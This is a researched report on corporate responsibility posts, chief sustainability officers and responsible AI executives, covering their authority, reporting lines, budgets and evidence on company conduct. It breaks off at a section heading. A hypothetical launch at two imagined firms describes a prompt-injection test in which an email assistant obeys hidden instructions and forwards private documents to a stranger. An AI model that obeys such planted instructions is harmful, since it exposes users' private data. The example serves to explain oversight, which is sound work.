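# Chief sustainability officers and responsible AI executives: their authority and their effects

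## What is a responsibility executive, and what would real authority look like?

A responsibility executive is a senior employee whom a company formally assigns to limit the harm it does. The most common kind is the chief sustainability officer (CSO), who is responsible for the company's environmental and social performance. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence have added a newer kind, the responsible AI executive, who works on AI ethics, safety or catastrophic risk. Some of these executives can stop a product or change a budget, while others mostly write reports. The title is the same either way, so anyone who wants to know whether these posts do any good has to start with what the holder is allowed to decide.

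### The posts

The chemical company DuPont made Linda Fisher its chief sustainability officer (CSO) in 2004, and DuPont (2016) describes itself as the first publicly traded company to name one. US public companies had 29 CSOs in 2011 and 95 in 2020, according to Olynec (2022), *Why sustainability lies at the heart of leadership*. Weinreb Group, the recruiting firm that keeps the count, reports 215 at the end of 2024 in *Staying the Course in an Era of Increased Regulation and Political Volatility* (2025). That figure includes only people whose title contains the exact words "chief sustainability officer", so it leaves out heads of sustainability with other titles.

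A CSO's job can vary even within one company. Fisher was also DuPont's vice president for safety, health and environment. In a 2010 interview with the business magazine Site Selection, she described her role as giving strategic direction on matters such as the company's carbon footprint. When she retired in 2016, her successor, Krysta Harden, took the CSO title together with responsibility for public policy, government affairs, philanthropy, product stewardship and regulatory work, and worked from Washington.

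Responsible AI posts are newer. Microsoft formed a research-led committee on AI ethics in 2017, adopted principles in 2018 and opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, according to its *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*. Natasha Crampton leads that office and has been the company's first chief responsible AI officer since 2019, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's conference profile, *Natasha Crampton*. She still held the title on September 1, 2026, when she signed a post on the company's policy blog, Microsoft's *Responsible AI*.

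Two more specialized posts, the head of preparedness at OpenAI and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, date from 2023. Both exist because of a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe AI risks and what it does when it finds them. One such risk is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A chief responsible AI officer usually has a broader remit that also covers everyday problems such as unfair or false outputs.

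### Five tests of authority

A company can give an executive some kinds of authority and withhold others. Trellis reported that in 2011 all 29 American CSOs had their own budgets, but only 12 sat on the executive committees that made their companies' strategic decisions. Five tests together give a better picture of an executive's authority than budgets alone.

The officer's authority depends partly on who appoints them and who can remove them. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer at will, the officer takes some personal risk in opposing the chief executive, regardless of written policy. Requiring board approval for any dismissal lowers that risk.

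An officer's authority also depends on the reporting line, meaning whom the officer answers to. That person sets the officer's priorities and decides which warnings to pass up. In Weinreb Group's survey, which 69 of 220 CSOs answered, the share who report through the legal department rose from 10% in 2023 to 21% in 2025. It isn't clear whether this change gives CSOs more authority. Renee Henze, CSO of the ingredients maker IFF, reports to the general counsel and says this gives her team more legal resources while she keeps regular contact with the chief executive and the board. But a general counsel's first concern is the company's legal exposure, so the many harms that are legal may get less attention.

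An officer's authority also depends on their decision right, which is what they may formally do about a decision. The weakest is a right to advise, followed in increasing strength by rights to delay, to approve jointly with others, and to block. A veto is a right to block a decision unless a named higher body overrules it, so its strength depends on who that body is and what it must do to overrule. If a chief executive can overrule a veto informally, the officer has little more than a right to advise.

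Authority also depends on budget, staff and, in AI, computing power. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, a team has to run it many times, often on the same scarce chips that the product and research teams want. Among CSOs who answered the Weinreb Group survey, 57% named budget or resource constraints as a leading challenge. It also matters what the money is for. SAP's CSO runs a sustainability software business with its own profit and loss account, which gives the CSO real commercial power but doesn't necessarily give them authority over what the rest of SAP does.

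The last test is whether the officer can reach the board or the public without the chief executive's consent. Regular contact with the board, of the kind Henze describes, is useful, but a right to contact it is more useful, because an officer most needs the board when the chief executive would rather they didn't speak to it.

### One launch at two companies

Two imaginary AI companies of the same size, Alder and Birch, show how the tests work together. Each has a chief AI safety officer.

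| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Chief executive, at will | Chief executive appoints; only the board can remove |
| Reporting line | General counsel | Chief executive |
| Decision right | Advises the head of product | Must sign before any launch; the chief executive can overrule in writing, with a copy to the board |
| Resources | Two staff, borrowed computing time | Twenty staff, a reserved share of computing power |
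| Access to the board | Through the chief executive | Meets the board's risk committee alone every quarter |

Each company is ten days from releasing an assistant that reads a user's email and acts on it. The officer's team hides instructions in some test emails, and in 6 of 200 trials the assistant follows them and forwards private documents to a stranger. The officer and the head of product both take reasonable positions on what to do next. The officer wants five weeks for a fix. The head of product replies that such attacks will be rarer in ordinary use, that a competitor is about to release the same thing, and that the company can patch the assistant after release.

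At Alder, the officer writes a memo. The head of product reads it, disagrees, adds a warning to the settings page and launches on schedule, without breaking any rule.

At Birch, the officer declines to sign, and the launch stops. The head of product must then go to the chief executive, who may overrule the officer but must explain why in writing, knowing that the board will read it. The chief executive looks for a way to avoid writing that explanation. The assistant launches on the original date, unable to forward anything, and the forwarding feature arrives five weeks later.

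The Birch officer did not get everything. But if nobody takes further action, the product waits at Birch, whereas it ships at Alder. The Alder officer therefore has to persuade others to hold the product back, while at Birch the people who want to ship it have to make the case.

Changing one row of the table can change the result. If Birch's chief executive could dismiss the officer at will, appointing a new officer who was more willing to sign would be quicker than the letter. Resources matter even earlier in the process. If Alder's product team had refused to lend computing time, the officer there might have run only 20 trials instead of 200. With a true failure rate of 3%, 20 trials turn up no failures about 54% of the time (0.97^20). In that case the officer would have had nothing to write a memo about, and even the power to veto would not have helped.

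An outsider would struggle to tell the two companies apart, because both can truthfully announce that their chief AI safety officer reviewed the product before launch. Counting refusals doesn't show which officer has real authority either. An officer who never withholds a signature may be approving products without scrutiny, or may work with product teams that fix problems early because they know the officer might refuse to sign. Alder's officer might well have won the argument if the chief executive had trusted them. That kind of influence is real, but it lasts only as long as the relationship. The five tests cover what an officer can still do when persuasion fails.

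### Decoupling and the symbolic appointment

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered one explanation for why a company would create a post like Alder's. They separated an organization's formal structure of offices, positions and programs from the work people do there every day. They proposed that organizations add offices because society has come to expect them, as well as to coordinate complicated work, which was the standard explanation at the time. Courts, investors and an organization's own employees see it as prudent if it has the expected departments and negligent if it doesn't. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations myths, meaning that people take them for granted whether or not anyone has checked that the offices work. Their examples included safety departments and the programs that organizations adopt when pollution becomes a public issue.

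The offices an organization is expected to have can conflict with its actual work, because general rules fit particular cases badly, following them costs money, and different expectations contradict one another. Close inspection would keep exposing this mismatch, so, on this theory, the organization inspects itself less. Managers leave the matter to professionals whom they do not supervise closely, keep the goals vague and avoid data on results. Hospitals, Meyer and Rowan write, treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. This gap between an organization's formal structures or policies and what it does is called decoupling. A symbolic appointment is a form of decoupling in which a post signals concern to outsiders but has little influence on decisions.

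The paper is purely theoretical and ends with a list of studies that might test it. It predicts that decoupling will be most common where output is hard to judge, which applies directly to responsibility executives because their output is largely harm that didn't happen.

In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Lauren Edelman asked what sort of law encourages such offices, using the example of American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations on her work, she identified three conditions: the law is ambiguous, it constrains an employer's procedures, and its enforcement is weak. Employers then have to work out for themselves what compliance looks like, and a new office or officer is a visible way to demonstrate it. If one employer's approach survives a challenge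 in court, others copy it. In a 1999 study, Edelman and two co-authors examined how courts treated the internal grievance procedures that employers had set up partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Some judges, but not all, came to accept the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had made a reasonable effort, whether or not it reduced discrimination.

Corporate compliance officers, who are supposed to keep a company within the law, are a good test of how far the idea of decoupling applies. RAND (2014) observed that many companies had strengthened their compliance programs and the officers who led them, partly in response to federal sentencing guidelines, while fraud and misconduct remained a serious problem. That pattern fits decoupling, but it could also arise if the officers prevented a good deal of misconduct and much still occurred. Companies themselves may not know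 which explanation is right. Langevoort, in *Cultures of Compliance*, argues that compliance practices seem to spread more through pressure to conform than through hard evidence, and quotes one officer on the company's own program: "We just don't know if it works."

### How a symbolic post can gain substance

A chief sustainability officer appointed to improve a company's image can still change what the company does. Critics dismissed early CSO appointments as window dressing, and DuPont may have hired Fisher to improve a poor environmental image, according to the magazine Corporate Knights. Yet the magazine also credits her with changes over 12 years that led to notable reductions in pollution. This is a single case told in retrospect, with no similar company alongside it to show what would have happened without her. Fisher also ran safety, health and environment, and her influence may have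 come more from that job than from the CSO title.

Part of the explanation is that companies fill these posts with people who take the work seriously. Meyer and Rowan, who are often read as cynics, denied that this kind of ceremony is fraud. They wrote that employees who commit themselves to the official picture also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage." A company that wants a credible symbol has to hire a credible person, who will tend to have plans for the job.

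Responsibility executives also hire staff and make allies. Kelly and Dobbin, in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, traced this among the specialists whom American employers hired in the 1970s, when the government was actively enforcing antidiscrimination law but had not made clear what compliance required. The Reagan administration cut enforcement in the early 1980s. By then the programs no longer depended on legal threat alone, because the specialists had become a constituency for them inside the companies and kept many of the practices going under the new name of diversity management. A program can survive this way and still do little about discrimination.

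In Hawn and Ioannou's model, a company may respond to outside pressure symbolically, substantively or not at all, depending on how salient the issue seems to its decision-makers and the costs and benefits they expect from acting. A scandal or a new law can change both within weeks, and a company that already has an officer then has someone who knows the problem. When an issue fades, a company can cut the officer's staff and budget but keep the title, so any assessment of a post should state the date it applies to.

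### Conduct and concessions

If this kind of authority matters, it should affect what companies do, most obviously their conduct, such as their emissions, accidents and unsafe products, but also how they respond to critics. Activists engage in private politics when they try to change a company's conduct by pressuring it directly, for instance with a boycott or a public campaign, rather than through the state. A concession is a change in policy or conduct that the company makes in the direction its critics demanded, and receptivity is how readily it engages with or yields to such demands. Birch would have made a concession if it had dropped the forwarding feature after a privacy group threatened a boycott, but its five-week delay was not one, because nobody outside the company had asked for it. A company may respond to critics without improving its conduct, for example by yielding on something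 that requires no sacrifice or by promising a change it never makes. Appointing a responsibility executive can itself be a concession, in which case the pressure came before the appointment and may also explain the company's later concessions.

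## Why do companies create these posts, and how much power do the holders get?

Many of these appointments follow outside pressure, though chief executives also react to what their competitors do. The holder's power depends heavily on the chief executive's attitude. In both sustainability and AI, much of the work is persuading colleagues who are free to say no.

### What leads to an appointment

A company that has done visible harm has a reason to create the post or strengthen it. An American Association for Physician Leadership article on the CSO's role describes companies, many of them in controversial sectors. Some gave their sustainability staff more power after mismanaging their worst effects on outsiders. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work at 19 organizations. The most common account was that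 the organization acted only when the press or a regulator pushed it. In several cases, management set up a full-time team only after staff volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were going into products.

The effect of competitors is harder to isolate, because a scandal, a new law and a rival's appointment can all happen in the same year. To separate such influences, Wang, Fu and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment on chief executives, described in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* (Journal of Management Studies, 2024). In this type of experiment, participants make a decision about each of several invented cases that differ in many features at once. The executives decided whether to appoint a CSO in each case, and the researchers calculated how much each feature influenced their decisions. The features included how responsibly and how irresponsibly other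 companies in the industry behaved.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, chief executives saw competitors that behaved better as a threat, since customers, investors and others might come to prefer those companies. When competitors behaved worse, appointing an officer was a way to keep a distance from them. How strongly a chief executive reacted also depended on personal characteristics. The method's weakness is that nobody in such an experiment has to pay the new officer or give up any authority to them, so Wang and colleagues learned more about what makes chief executives consider an appointment than about how many would make one.

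Expectations also differ between countries. *The Chief Officer of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Strand, 2013) searched the top management teams of 1,000 of the largest public corporations in the United States and Scandinavia for job titles that mentioned social responsibility, sustainability or something similar. Scandinavian companies were significantly more likely to have one. That fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that organizations add the offices their society expects, but Scandinavia also has different laws and different owners, and a count of titles can't separate these explanations. There is more direct evidence that regulation changes the job than that it causes appointments. In Weinreb Group's 2025 survey, 87% of the CSOs who responded were spending more time on compliance than two years earlier.

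Appointments also come in waves. Companies appointed almost as many CSOs in 2020 and 2021 as in the previous eight years, according to strategy+business' *Positioning your chief sustainability officer for success*. The figure comes from a study of 1,640 companies by Strategy&, the strategy arm of the consultancy PwC, which tracked appointments through press and company announcements in English. This method misses unpublicized appointments, so part of the increase may reflect greater publicity. More than half of the world's largest companies still had no CSO in December 2023 (Hickok, 2023, *More than half of the world's largest companies don't have a chief*).

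Earlier counts depend a good deal on how "CSO" is defined. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer* reports that 25 S&P 500 companies had a CSO in 2004 and 90 had one in 2014. Both figures probably include people who did the same job under another title, whom Weinreb Group leaves out.

The number of chief sustainability officers (CSOs) at US public companies has fallen for the first time since Weinreb Group began counting. *The 2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* (2026) lists 193 on July 1, 2026, down from 216 in the previous count. Officers left at about the usual rate, roughly 36% between counts, but the rate of new appointments fell to 24% from its usual level of around 62%. AT&T, Boeing and Honeywell each had a CSO on the 2025 list but have none on the 2026 list.

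According to Trellis' *CSO headcount at US companies falls for first time in 15 years* (2026), some companies had created the post for appearances, and their leaders felt free to leave it vacant once the pressure to be seen acting on climate eased. Ellen Weinreb, who founded the recruiting firm, gives other explanations for the fall. Some officers have dropped "sustainability" from their title but kept the responsibility, and some companies have moved the work into other departments. At the environmental services company WM, for example, Tara Hemmer went from CSO to chief operating officer in May 2026. Weinreb also calls the fall a single data point and not a trend. Its exact size is uncertain because her firm changed its rules for who qualifies between the two lists.

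Still, the timing is hard to explain if companies created these posts purely to get work done, because less public attention is not a good reason to leave a necessary job empty. Lighter regulation might be a good reason, but in the United States it came at the same time as the drop in attention, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Reporting lines, budgets and pay

Nearly all the figures on CSOs' power come from surveys by businesses that sell services to CSOs or their employers. These businesses benefit if readers think the job matters, so their figures are more credible when they show that CSOs have little power.

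Four organizations have asked whom CSOs report to. Two of them, Weinreb Group and Egon Zehnder, are recruiters. Deloitte, which published the *2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Benchmarking Survey Report* (2026), is a consultancy that also assesses companies' sustainability departments. Trellis, which published *State of the Sustainability Profession 2026* (2026), is a media and events company that drew most of its respondents from its own readers and clients.

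| Survey | Who answered | Share reporting to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Weinreb Group | 69 CSOs at US public companies | 33% in January 2025, 14% in July 2026 |
| Trellis | More than 500 sustainability professionals at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue | 30% of teams in 2024, 18% in 2026 |
| Deloitte | 106 CSOs, mostly at US companies | 11% in 2026, much the same in 2025 |
| Egon Zehnder | CSOs, including people with a second senior job | 50% overall; 38% of those with no other job |

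The samples are small. Weinreb Group's drop is from about 23 people in one survey to 10 in the next, and they weren't necessarily the same people. But Trellis found a similar drop in a much larger group, and all three 2026 figures are below one in five.

Egon Zehnder's higher figure comes partly from people who combine sustainability with another senior post, such as head of human resources or external affairs. Of these people, 71% report to the chief executive. Katy Motiey, for instance, is chief legal, administrative and sustainability officer at the networking company Extreme Networks. Such an officer may have plenty of authority, but it shouldn't be credited to the sustainability title.

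Surveys disagree even more about how many CSOs belong to the top team. In 2023 three-quarters of American CSOs belonged to the executive leadership team, according to a Weinreb Group survey cited by Stanford Graduate School of Business. Deloitte's figure for 2026 is 18%. Most CSOs are unlikely to have lost their seats in three years. The surveys probably reached people of different rank, since 40% of Deloitte's respondents held the title of vice president, and "executive leadership team" can mean a wider group than the few people who run the company.

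Sustainability teams are usually small. Weinreb Group reports an average of 20 people, but a few companies with teams of hundreds pull the average up. In Deloitte's data, the average is more than three times the median. Trellis found that at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees, about two-thirds of central sustainability teams had five people or fewer. At larger companies, about half had more than ten. Ellen Weinreb told Trellis that the average number of people reporting directly to a CSO had risen from four to eight over 12 years.

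CSOs differ widely in how much sustainability spending they control. More than a third of those in Deloitte's survey directly controlled less than a quarter of what their company spent on sustainability, and a similar share controlled more than three-quarters. After staff, the CSOs' three largest expenses were all for collecting data, measuring and reporting. They also had, on average, twice as many full-time employees working on reporting and disclosure as on developing sustainable products, which left them better equipped to measure their company's emissions than to reduce them.

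In the same survey, 57% of respondents had been CSO at their company for two to five years, so most took the job during or after the hiring wave. The most common base salary was $250,000 to $350,000, which 41% earned. Trellis found that compensation for senior sustainability executives fell slightly between 2024 and 2026.

Surveys of current officers probably understate the retreat, because companies that have abolished the post have no officer to respond. In Weinreb Group's survey, 20% of CSOs said their budget had been cut since January 2025. Trellis, which surveyed sustainability staff more widely, found that 33% of companies had cut their sustainability budgets over two years, up from 9% in its 2024 survey. But 44% had increased spending, so most large companies haven't abandoned the work.

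The chief executive's attitude seems to matter more than the post's position on the organization chart. Spencer Stuart (2022), another recruiter, reported that 91% of sustainability leaders had their chief executive's active support, up from 49% in 2016, but that many still wanted authority and resources to go with it. That support has since weakened. In Trellis's surveys, the share of professionals who saw their chief executive as at least modestly positive about sustainability fell from 86% in 2022 to 67% in 2026. For a decade, the balance between companies raising and cutting their sustainability budgets has closely followed such attitudes.

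A change of chief executive can undo a program quickly. A CSO at an American manufacturer told Trellis that the company had gone through three chief executives since 2022. The first was ambitious and wanted the reputation, the second cared about practical impact, and the third dismissed anything without a clear financial return. At a German technology company, a new chief executive abolished the sustainability department.

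This makes the reporting line harder to interpret. Among companies whose sustainability team reported to the chief executive, 21% had cut the team's budget, compared with 36% of those where it reported to finance. Direct access to the chief executive may have protected the budget. But it is at least as likely that chief executives who care about sustainability both keep the team close and fund it. If so, giving the officer a more senior reporting line at an indifferent company would change little. CSOs seem aware that their formal authority is limited. When Weinreb Group asked them in 2026 what was essential to success in the job, the most common answer, given by 55%, was the ability to influence without authority.

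### Doing the work without a veto

Interviews with responsible AI staff show more closely what it is like to have influence without authority. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019, when the field was young. Of these, 14 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official job. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Few people in either group were executives. They are closer to the staff who would work under a chief responsible AI officer, and their experience indicates how much authority their companies had passed down.

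Both studies had authors with ties to the industry. Three of the first study's four authors were affiliated with Accenture or Spotify. One of the second study's four authors worked at Google, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI funded that study.

According to Ali and colleagues, product teams were mostly friendly, and engineers said they were happy to help ethics staff, but they ran out of time as launch dates approached. Leaders set those dates partly to satisfy investors. Product managers controlled the staff and money for any extra work, so ethics staff often had to ask them to pay for a fairness test or a new dataset from the product's budget. Teams also tended to bring in ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection meant delaying the launch or rushing to fix the problem. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics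 team when it got in the way of a launch.

The staff developed ways around this. Some found out who was influential on a product team and made sure that person was there when they presented results. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies (the names are pseudonyms), learned each team's jargon and almost never said "fairness" or "ethics". She told teams she had come to help make a better product. In the earlier study, one person took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to the right managers. Others warned of exposure by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, asking in meetings "What if ProPublica found out about...?" That tactic depends on journalists being willing to investigate, so even this internal argument relied on outside pressure.

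Ethics staff were at a disadvantage because they had no measure comparable to the users or revenue that product teams could count every quarter. James, an intern at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged, had to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw any that was strong enough. This in effect put the burden of proof on the people asking for caution, as at Alder, the imaginary company whose safety officer could only advise.

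Reorganizations did further damage by breaking up the relationships that the staff relied on. James had three bosses in three months.

This work could be hard on the people who did it. Some volunteers in the study by Rakova and colleagues risked their promotion because the work did not count in their performance reviews, and a few interviewees described stress. Some left their organizations within a year of the interview. Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalized groups often felt most obliged to speak up and faced the most risk when they did. Many interviewees cited the example of Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

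These accounts may be gloomier than average because people with a grievance have more reason to talk. But people with the worst experiences may have had the most to lose by talking, which would bias the accounts the other way. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

A minority of interviewees described a better arrangement. At a few companies, every product team had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any product that the assessment marked as a sensitive use. The staff who had worked under such rules mostly liked them. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to fix a typical AI company. Several groups wanted employees, internal committees, investors and board members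 all to have the power to stop a project, with no other consideration able to override it. This goes further than an ordinary veto, and it would make a company very hard to run, since almost anyone could end a project and nobody could restart it. The participants were self-selected and already cared about the subject, but the power to stop a project was also what the ethics staff in the interviews most lacked.

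### A symbol or a coordinator?

A post with a team of five and no power to block anything looks symbolic. David Larcker of Stanford has asked whether such posts are "a little bit of window dressing", and *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance* (Peters, Sanchez and Romi, 2018) concluded that creating one may be more symbolic than substantive. But a small team may be all a coordinator needs if other departments do the real work.

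Some sustainability executives have influence that a headcount of their central team or a list of its vetoes would not show. Chief Executive's *Should the Chief Sustainability Officer be Sustained?* reports that Wood Turner, vice president of sustainability innovation at the yogurt maker Stonyfield Farm, oversaw nine teams with 70 members from every part of the business, all of whom kept their ordinary jobs. At the trucking company YRC, the chief sustainability officer said the word "chief" in his title gave him credibility with the people who maintained the trucks.

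Miller and Serafeim (2014), in *Chief Sustainability Officers*, proposed a life cycle that allows for both kinds of post. They combined interviews with a survey, which covered 66 CSOs and people with similar duties in 27 industries, according to the blog post *Who Is the Chief Sustainability Officer?* (2014). In their account, companies begin at a compliance stage, move on to efficiency and may then reach innovation. The CSO's authority grows along the way. At the innovation stage, however, decision rights start to move to other departments, largely because the sustainability strategy has become so specific to the company's business. An officer with few decision rights could therefore be at a company that has barely started or at one that has reached the innovation stage.

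In a 2014 follow-up to his count of job titles, Strand described companies that removed the post from the top management team once the work had become routine. Risi and Wickert (2017) found that corporate responsibility managers could lose standing as their companies accepted their cause. PwC expected the same to happen to CSOs eventually, but thought it was still a long way off.

Some CSO posts have probably disappeared because they succeeded in spreading sustainability work to other departments, but figures from two surveys don't suggest that this is the usual reason for the fall in CSO numbers in 2026. Weinreb Group leans toward this explanation and has some evidence. Of the CSOs it surveyed, 42% reported more sustainability staff in other departments, while 28% reported growth in their own team. Trellis's larger survey points the other way. The share of companies with full-time sustainability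 staff outside the central team fell from 86% in 2024 to 80% in 2026, and companies were more likely to have added people to the central team than elsewhere. Some of Trellis's respondents also said that their team's move into legal, finance or another department reflected the lower priority that leaders gave the work.

Asking other departments is a more direct check. If a responsible AI team coordinates work across the company, the people building products should at least know that it exists. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. A director at another large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had criticized the company several times for racial bias in its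 algorithms. This sample is tiny, but if product managers haven't heard of a team, it probably isn't coordinating much of their work.

The coordinators' successes cost other departments little. YRC put its drivers in hotels overnight so that they didn't sleep in their cabs with the engine running. The rooms cost about as much as the diesel, and the drivers were more likely to stay with the company. In Deloitte's survey, operational efficiency and regulatory risk are the most common ways CSOs say they create value, and Kate's promise of a better product works the same way as YRC's hotel rooms. An officer can do a great deal of useful work of this kind without a veto.

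Ethics staff can have less power when the right answer is to delay a launch or drop a product. Dave, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He realized that if a serious problem came to light around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He also found that ethics staff could end up telling a team to stop without being senior enough to make that decision, and he left.

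## Do companies with a chief sustainability officer behave better?

Several statistical studies find that companies with a CSO do better than others on some measure of conduct. But one finds no average benefit, and another finds that companies with a CSO release more toxic pollution. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, and a company's ratings, its own reports and its emissions can move in different directions. The larger problem is that companies choose whether to appoint a CSO, and those that do may already have been changing.

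Black, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Compensation Incentives and the Effect of Chief Sustainability Officers*, also describe the earlier findings as mixed. By their definition, which includes a broad range of job titles, 39% of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies, had a sustainability executive in 2022, up from 11% in 2007.

### Doing good and doing less harm

Some of the most favorable evidence comes from Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*. They studied 442 S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014. To count as a CSO, a person had to belong to the top management team and have the explicit job of managing the company's social performance. They scored responsible and irresponsible activity separately, since a company can invest in cutting its carbon emissions and still sell an unsafe product. The scores covered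 community, diversity, employee relations, the environment and products.

Companies with a CSO scored 1.342 units higher on responsible activity and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible activity, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article by Guoli Chen, one of the three researchers. These units are points on standardized rating scales, so they can't be converted into tons of pollution or numbers of injuries. The effect on irresponsible activity is about two and a half times as large only if a unit means the same thing on both scales.

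Chen's explanation is that a CSO draws other executives' attention to social issues, and that people pay more attention to bad news than to good. A company gets some praise for giving its employees generous sick leave, but far more condemnation for polluting a river. A CSO should therefore find it easier to get colleagues' support for stopping the pollution than for improving sick leave.

The study's abstract reports that both the gain in responsible activity and the fall in irresponsible activity were larger at companies with a board committee on sustainability and in "culpable" industries such as tobacco. In Chen's longer account, however, the fall in irresponsible activity was larger with a committee but the gain in responsible activity was smaller, and the type of industry made a difference only to irresponsible activity. Chen suggests that directors and the CSO tend to agree on what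 the company should stop doing, but may disagree about what counts as doing good and may compete for money.

Marloes Korendijk and Rian Drogendijk found more socially responsible activity at companies with a CSO, according to the University of Groningen's *Beyond the Chief Sustainability Officer* (2024). The link was weaker at companies with diverse boards and in countries with high standards for corporate responsibility, which they interpret as a sign that diverse boards and high standards can substitute for a CSO. Having a committee on social responsibility made little measurable difference. Who sits on the committee may matter more than whether a company has one. *Corporate Sustainability Committees, Chief Sustainability Officers and Environmental Performance*, which covers large European companies from 2016 to 2018, found better environmental performance where committee members had sustainability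 expertise.

Peters and colleagues also studied S&P 500 companies but found no average benefit from appointing a CSO. Their sample covers 419 companies from 2002 to 2008 and includes 79 first appointments, 39 of them in 2007. They defined the post more broadly, counting environmental directors and vice presidents for sustainability. They measured behavior by the number of "concerns" that the rating firm KLD recorded about a company's treatment of the environment, communities, human rights, employees, diversity and products. The average company had 2.4 concerns.

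They then estimated how much a company's record changed over the one to four years after an appointment, compared with companies that made no appointment. They adjusted for size, profitability, debt, the earlier record and several features of the board. In the table, a positive number means fewer concerns, and a "better" earlier record means at most one concern in the year before.

| Years after appointment | All companies | Better earlier record | Worse earlier record |
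|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.68 | −0.46 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.92 | −0.51 |

Only two of these twelve estimates, 0.68 and 0.92, are statistically significant. Peters and colleagues suggest that companies with poor records may have appointed a CSO for show, while companies with good records already had the staff and culture to make use of one.

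The better companies started with at most one concern, so they had almost nothing to remove. The estimate of 0.92 for them probably means that they picked up fewer new concerns than similar companies without a CSO. That would still be a benefit, but it is different from fixing an existing problem.

The four-year estimates are also based on few appointments. The sample shrinks from 1,768 observations for one-year changes to 838 for four-year changes, roughly as it would if each extra year of follow-up removed the most recent year of appointments. If so, the four-year estimates use at most the 20 appointments made between 2002 and 2005, split between the two groups of companies.

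Peters and colleagues also expected officers with training or experience in environmental or social work to achieve more. About half of the 79 officers had this background. Those without it did worse at first, with 0.36 more concerns after one year, because of results at companies with poor records. But among companies with good records, the gain after four years was larger under officers without expertise (1.64) than under experts (0.75). Peters and colleagues propose that a strong company's culture shapes an inexperienced officer. That may be right, but with so few appointments the difference could easily be noise.

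### Toxic emissions

Emissions look like a firmer test than ratings, which depend on someone's judgment of a company. In *Do Chief Sustainability Officers Make Companies Greener?*, Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi (2019) studied the S&P 500 companies that had to report their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 2006 to 2011 (123 companies, according to Peters and colleagues). They expected companies with a CSO to pollute less, but found that they polluted more.

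The exception was companies that faced strict environmental regulation, where having a CSO was associated with better environmental performance. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi argue that enforcement makes companies monitor their emissions and answer for them. Enforcement may also help the CSO in internal arguments. A CSO who can tell a plant manager that an inspector will check has some of the regulator's authority, much as AI ethics staff relied on the influence of journalists when they asked what ProPublica might find out.

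This seems to conflict with Korendijk and Drogendijk's finding that a CSO matters less in countries with high standards, but the two results may be compatible because they concern different things. Cutting toxic emissions can be expensive, and a company may refuse to do it until a regulator insists. Many other socially responsible activities are cheaper, and where national standards are high, companies may already do most of them without a CSO.

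Researchers who tracked toxic releases from US manufacturing facilities from 2000 to 2020 reached a much more favorable result. They estimated that appointing a CSO can reduce releases by 20%, with especially notable reductions at facilities in underserved communities. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at facilities whose company appointed a CSO with the change at other facilities over the same period.

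Both findings could be accurate, since companies with a CSO may pollute more than other companies but less than they used to. Neither comparison alone shows what effect the officer had.

### Profits and share prices

The evidence on financial performance is more consistently positive. In *How does Sustainability Leadership Affect Firm Performance?*, Wiengarten, Lo and Lam (2015) found that companies that appointed a chief officer of corporate social responsibility had a higher return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns) under certain conditions. According to *Hiring a chief CSR officer improves firm performance*, a summary from Wiengarten's business school, Esade, the gain was greatest when the officer was a woman with a background in social responsibility. The gain was also larger if she came from inside the company and the post was new.

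The main advice, to hire such an officer, is therefore broader than the evidence supports. It is also unclear why these traits would matter. A company that promotes an experienced insider to a new senior post may have thought harder about the job than one that fills a vacancy, and that planning could explain the better results.

Fu and colleagues also looked at financial results, and Chen reports that companies that appointed a CSO had a higher Tobin's Q a year later. Tobin's Q compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, so a higher figure generally means that investors expect more from the business. In a 2020 study by Arora and three co-authors, which Black and colleagues summarize, share prices moved little when companies appointed highly paid CSOs, though the reaction was more favorable at companies with sustainability problems. Operating performance improved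 around the time of the appointments.

If investors thought the appointment itself would make a company more valuable, its share price should have risen when they heard the news. A rise that came only a year later could mean they were slow to see the benefit, but it could also reflect other things the company did that year.

Peters and colleagues found little sign that companies appoint a CSO because they are prosperous enough to afford one. In their data, profitability did not predict which companies would make an appointment, but greater age and income from abroad did.

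Even a solid financial effect would not show whether companies with a CSO behave better. A CSO can raise profits by cutting fuel use, which also reduces pollution, or by improving the company's reputation without changing how its factories operate.

### Why the measures disagree

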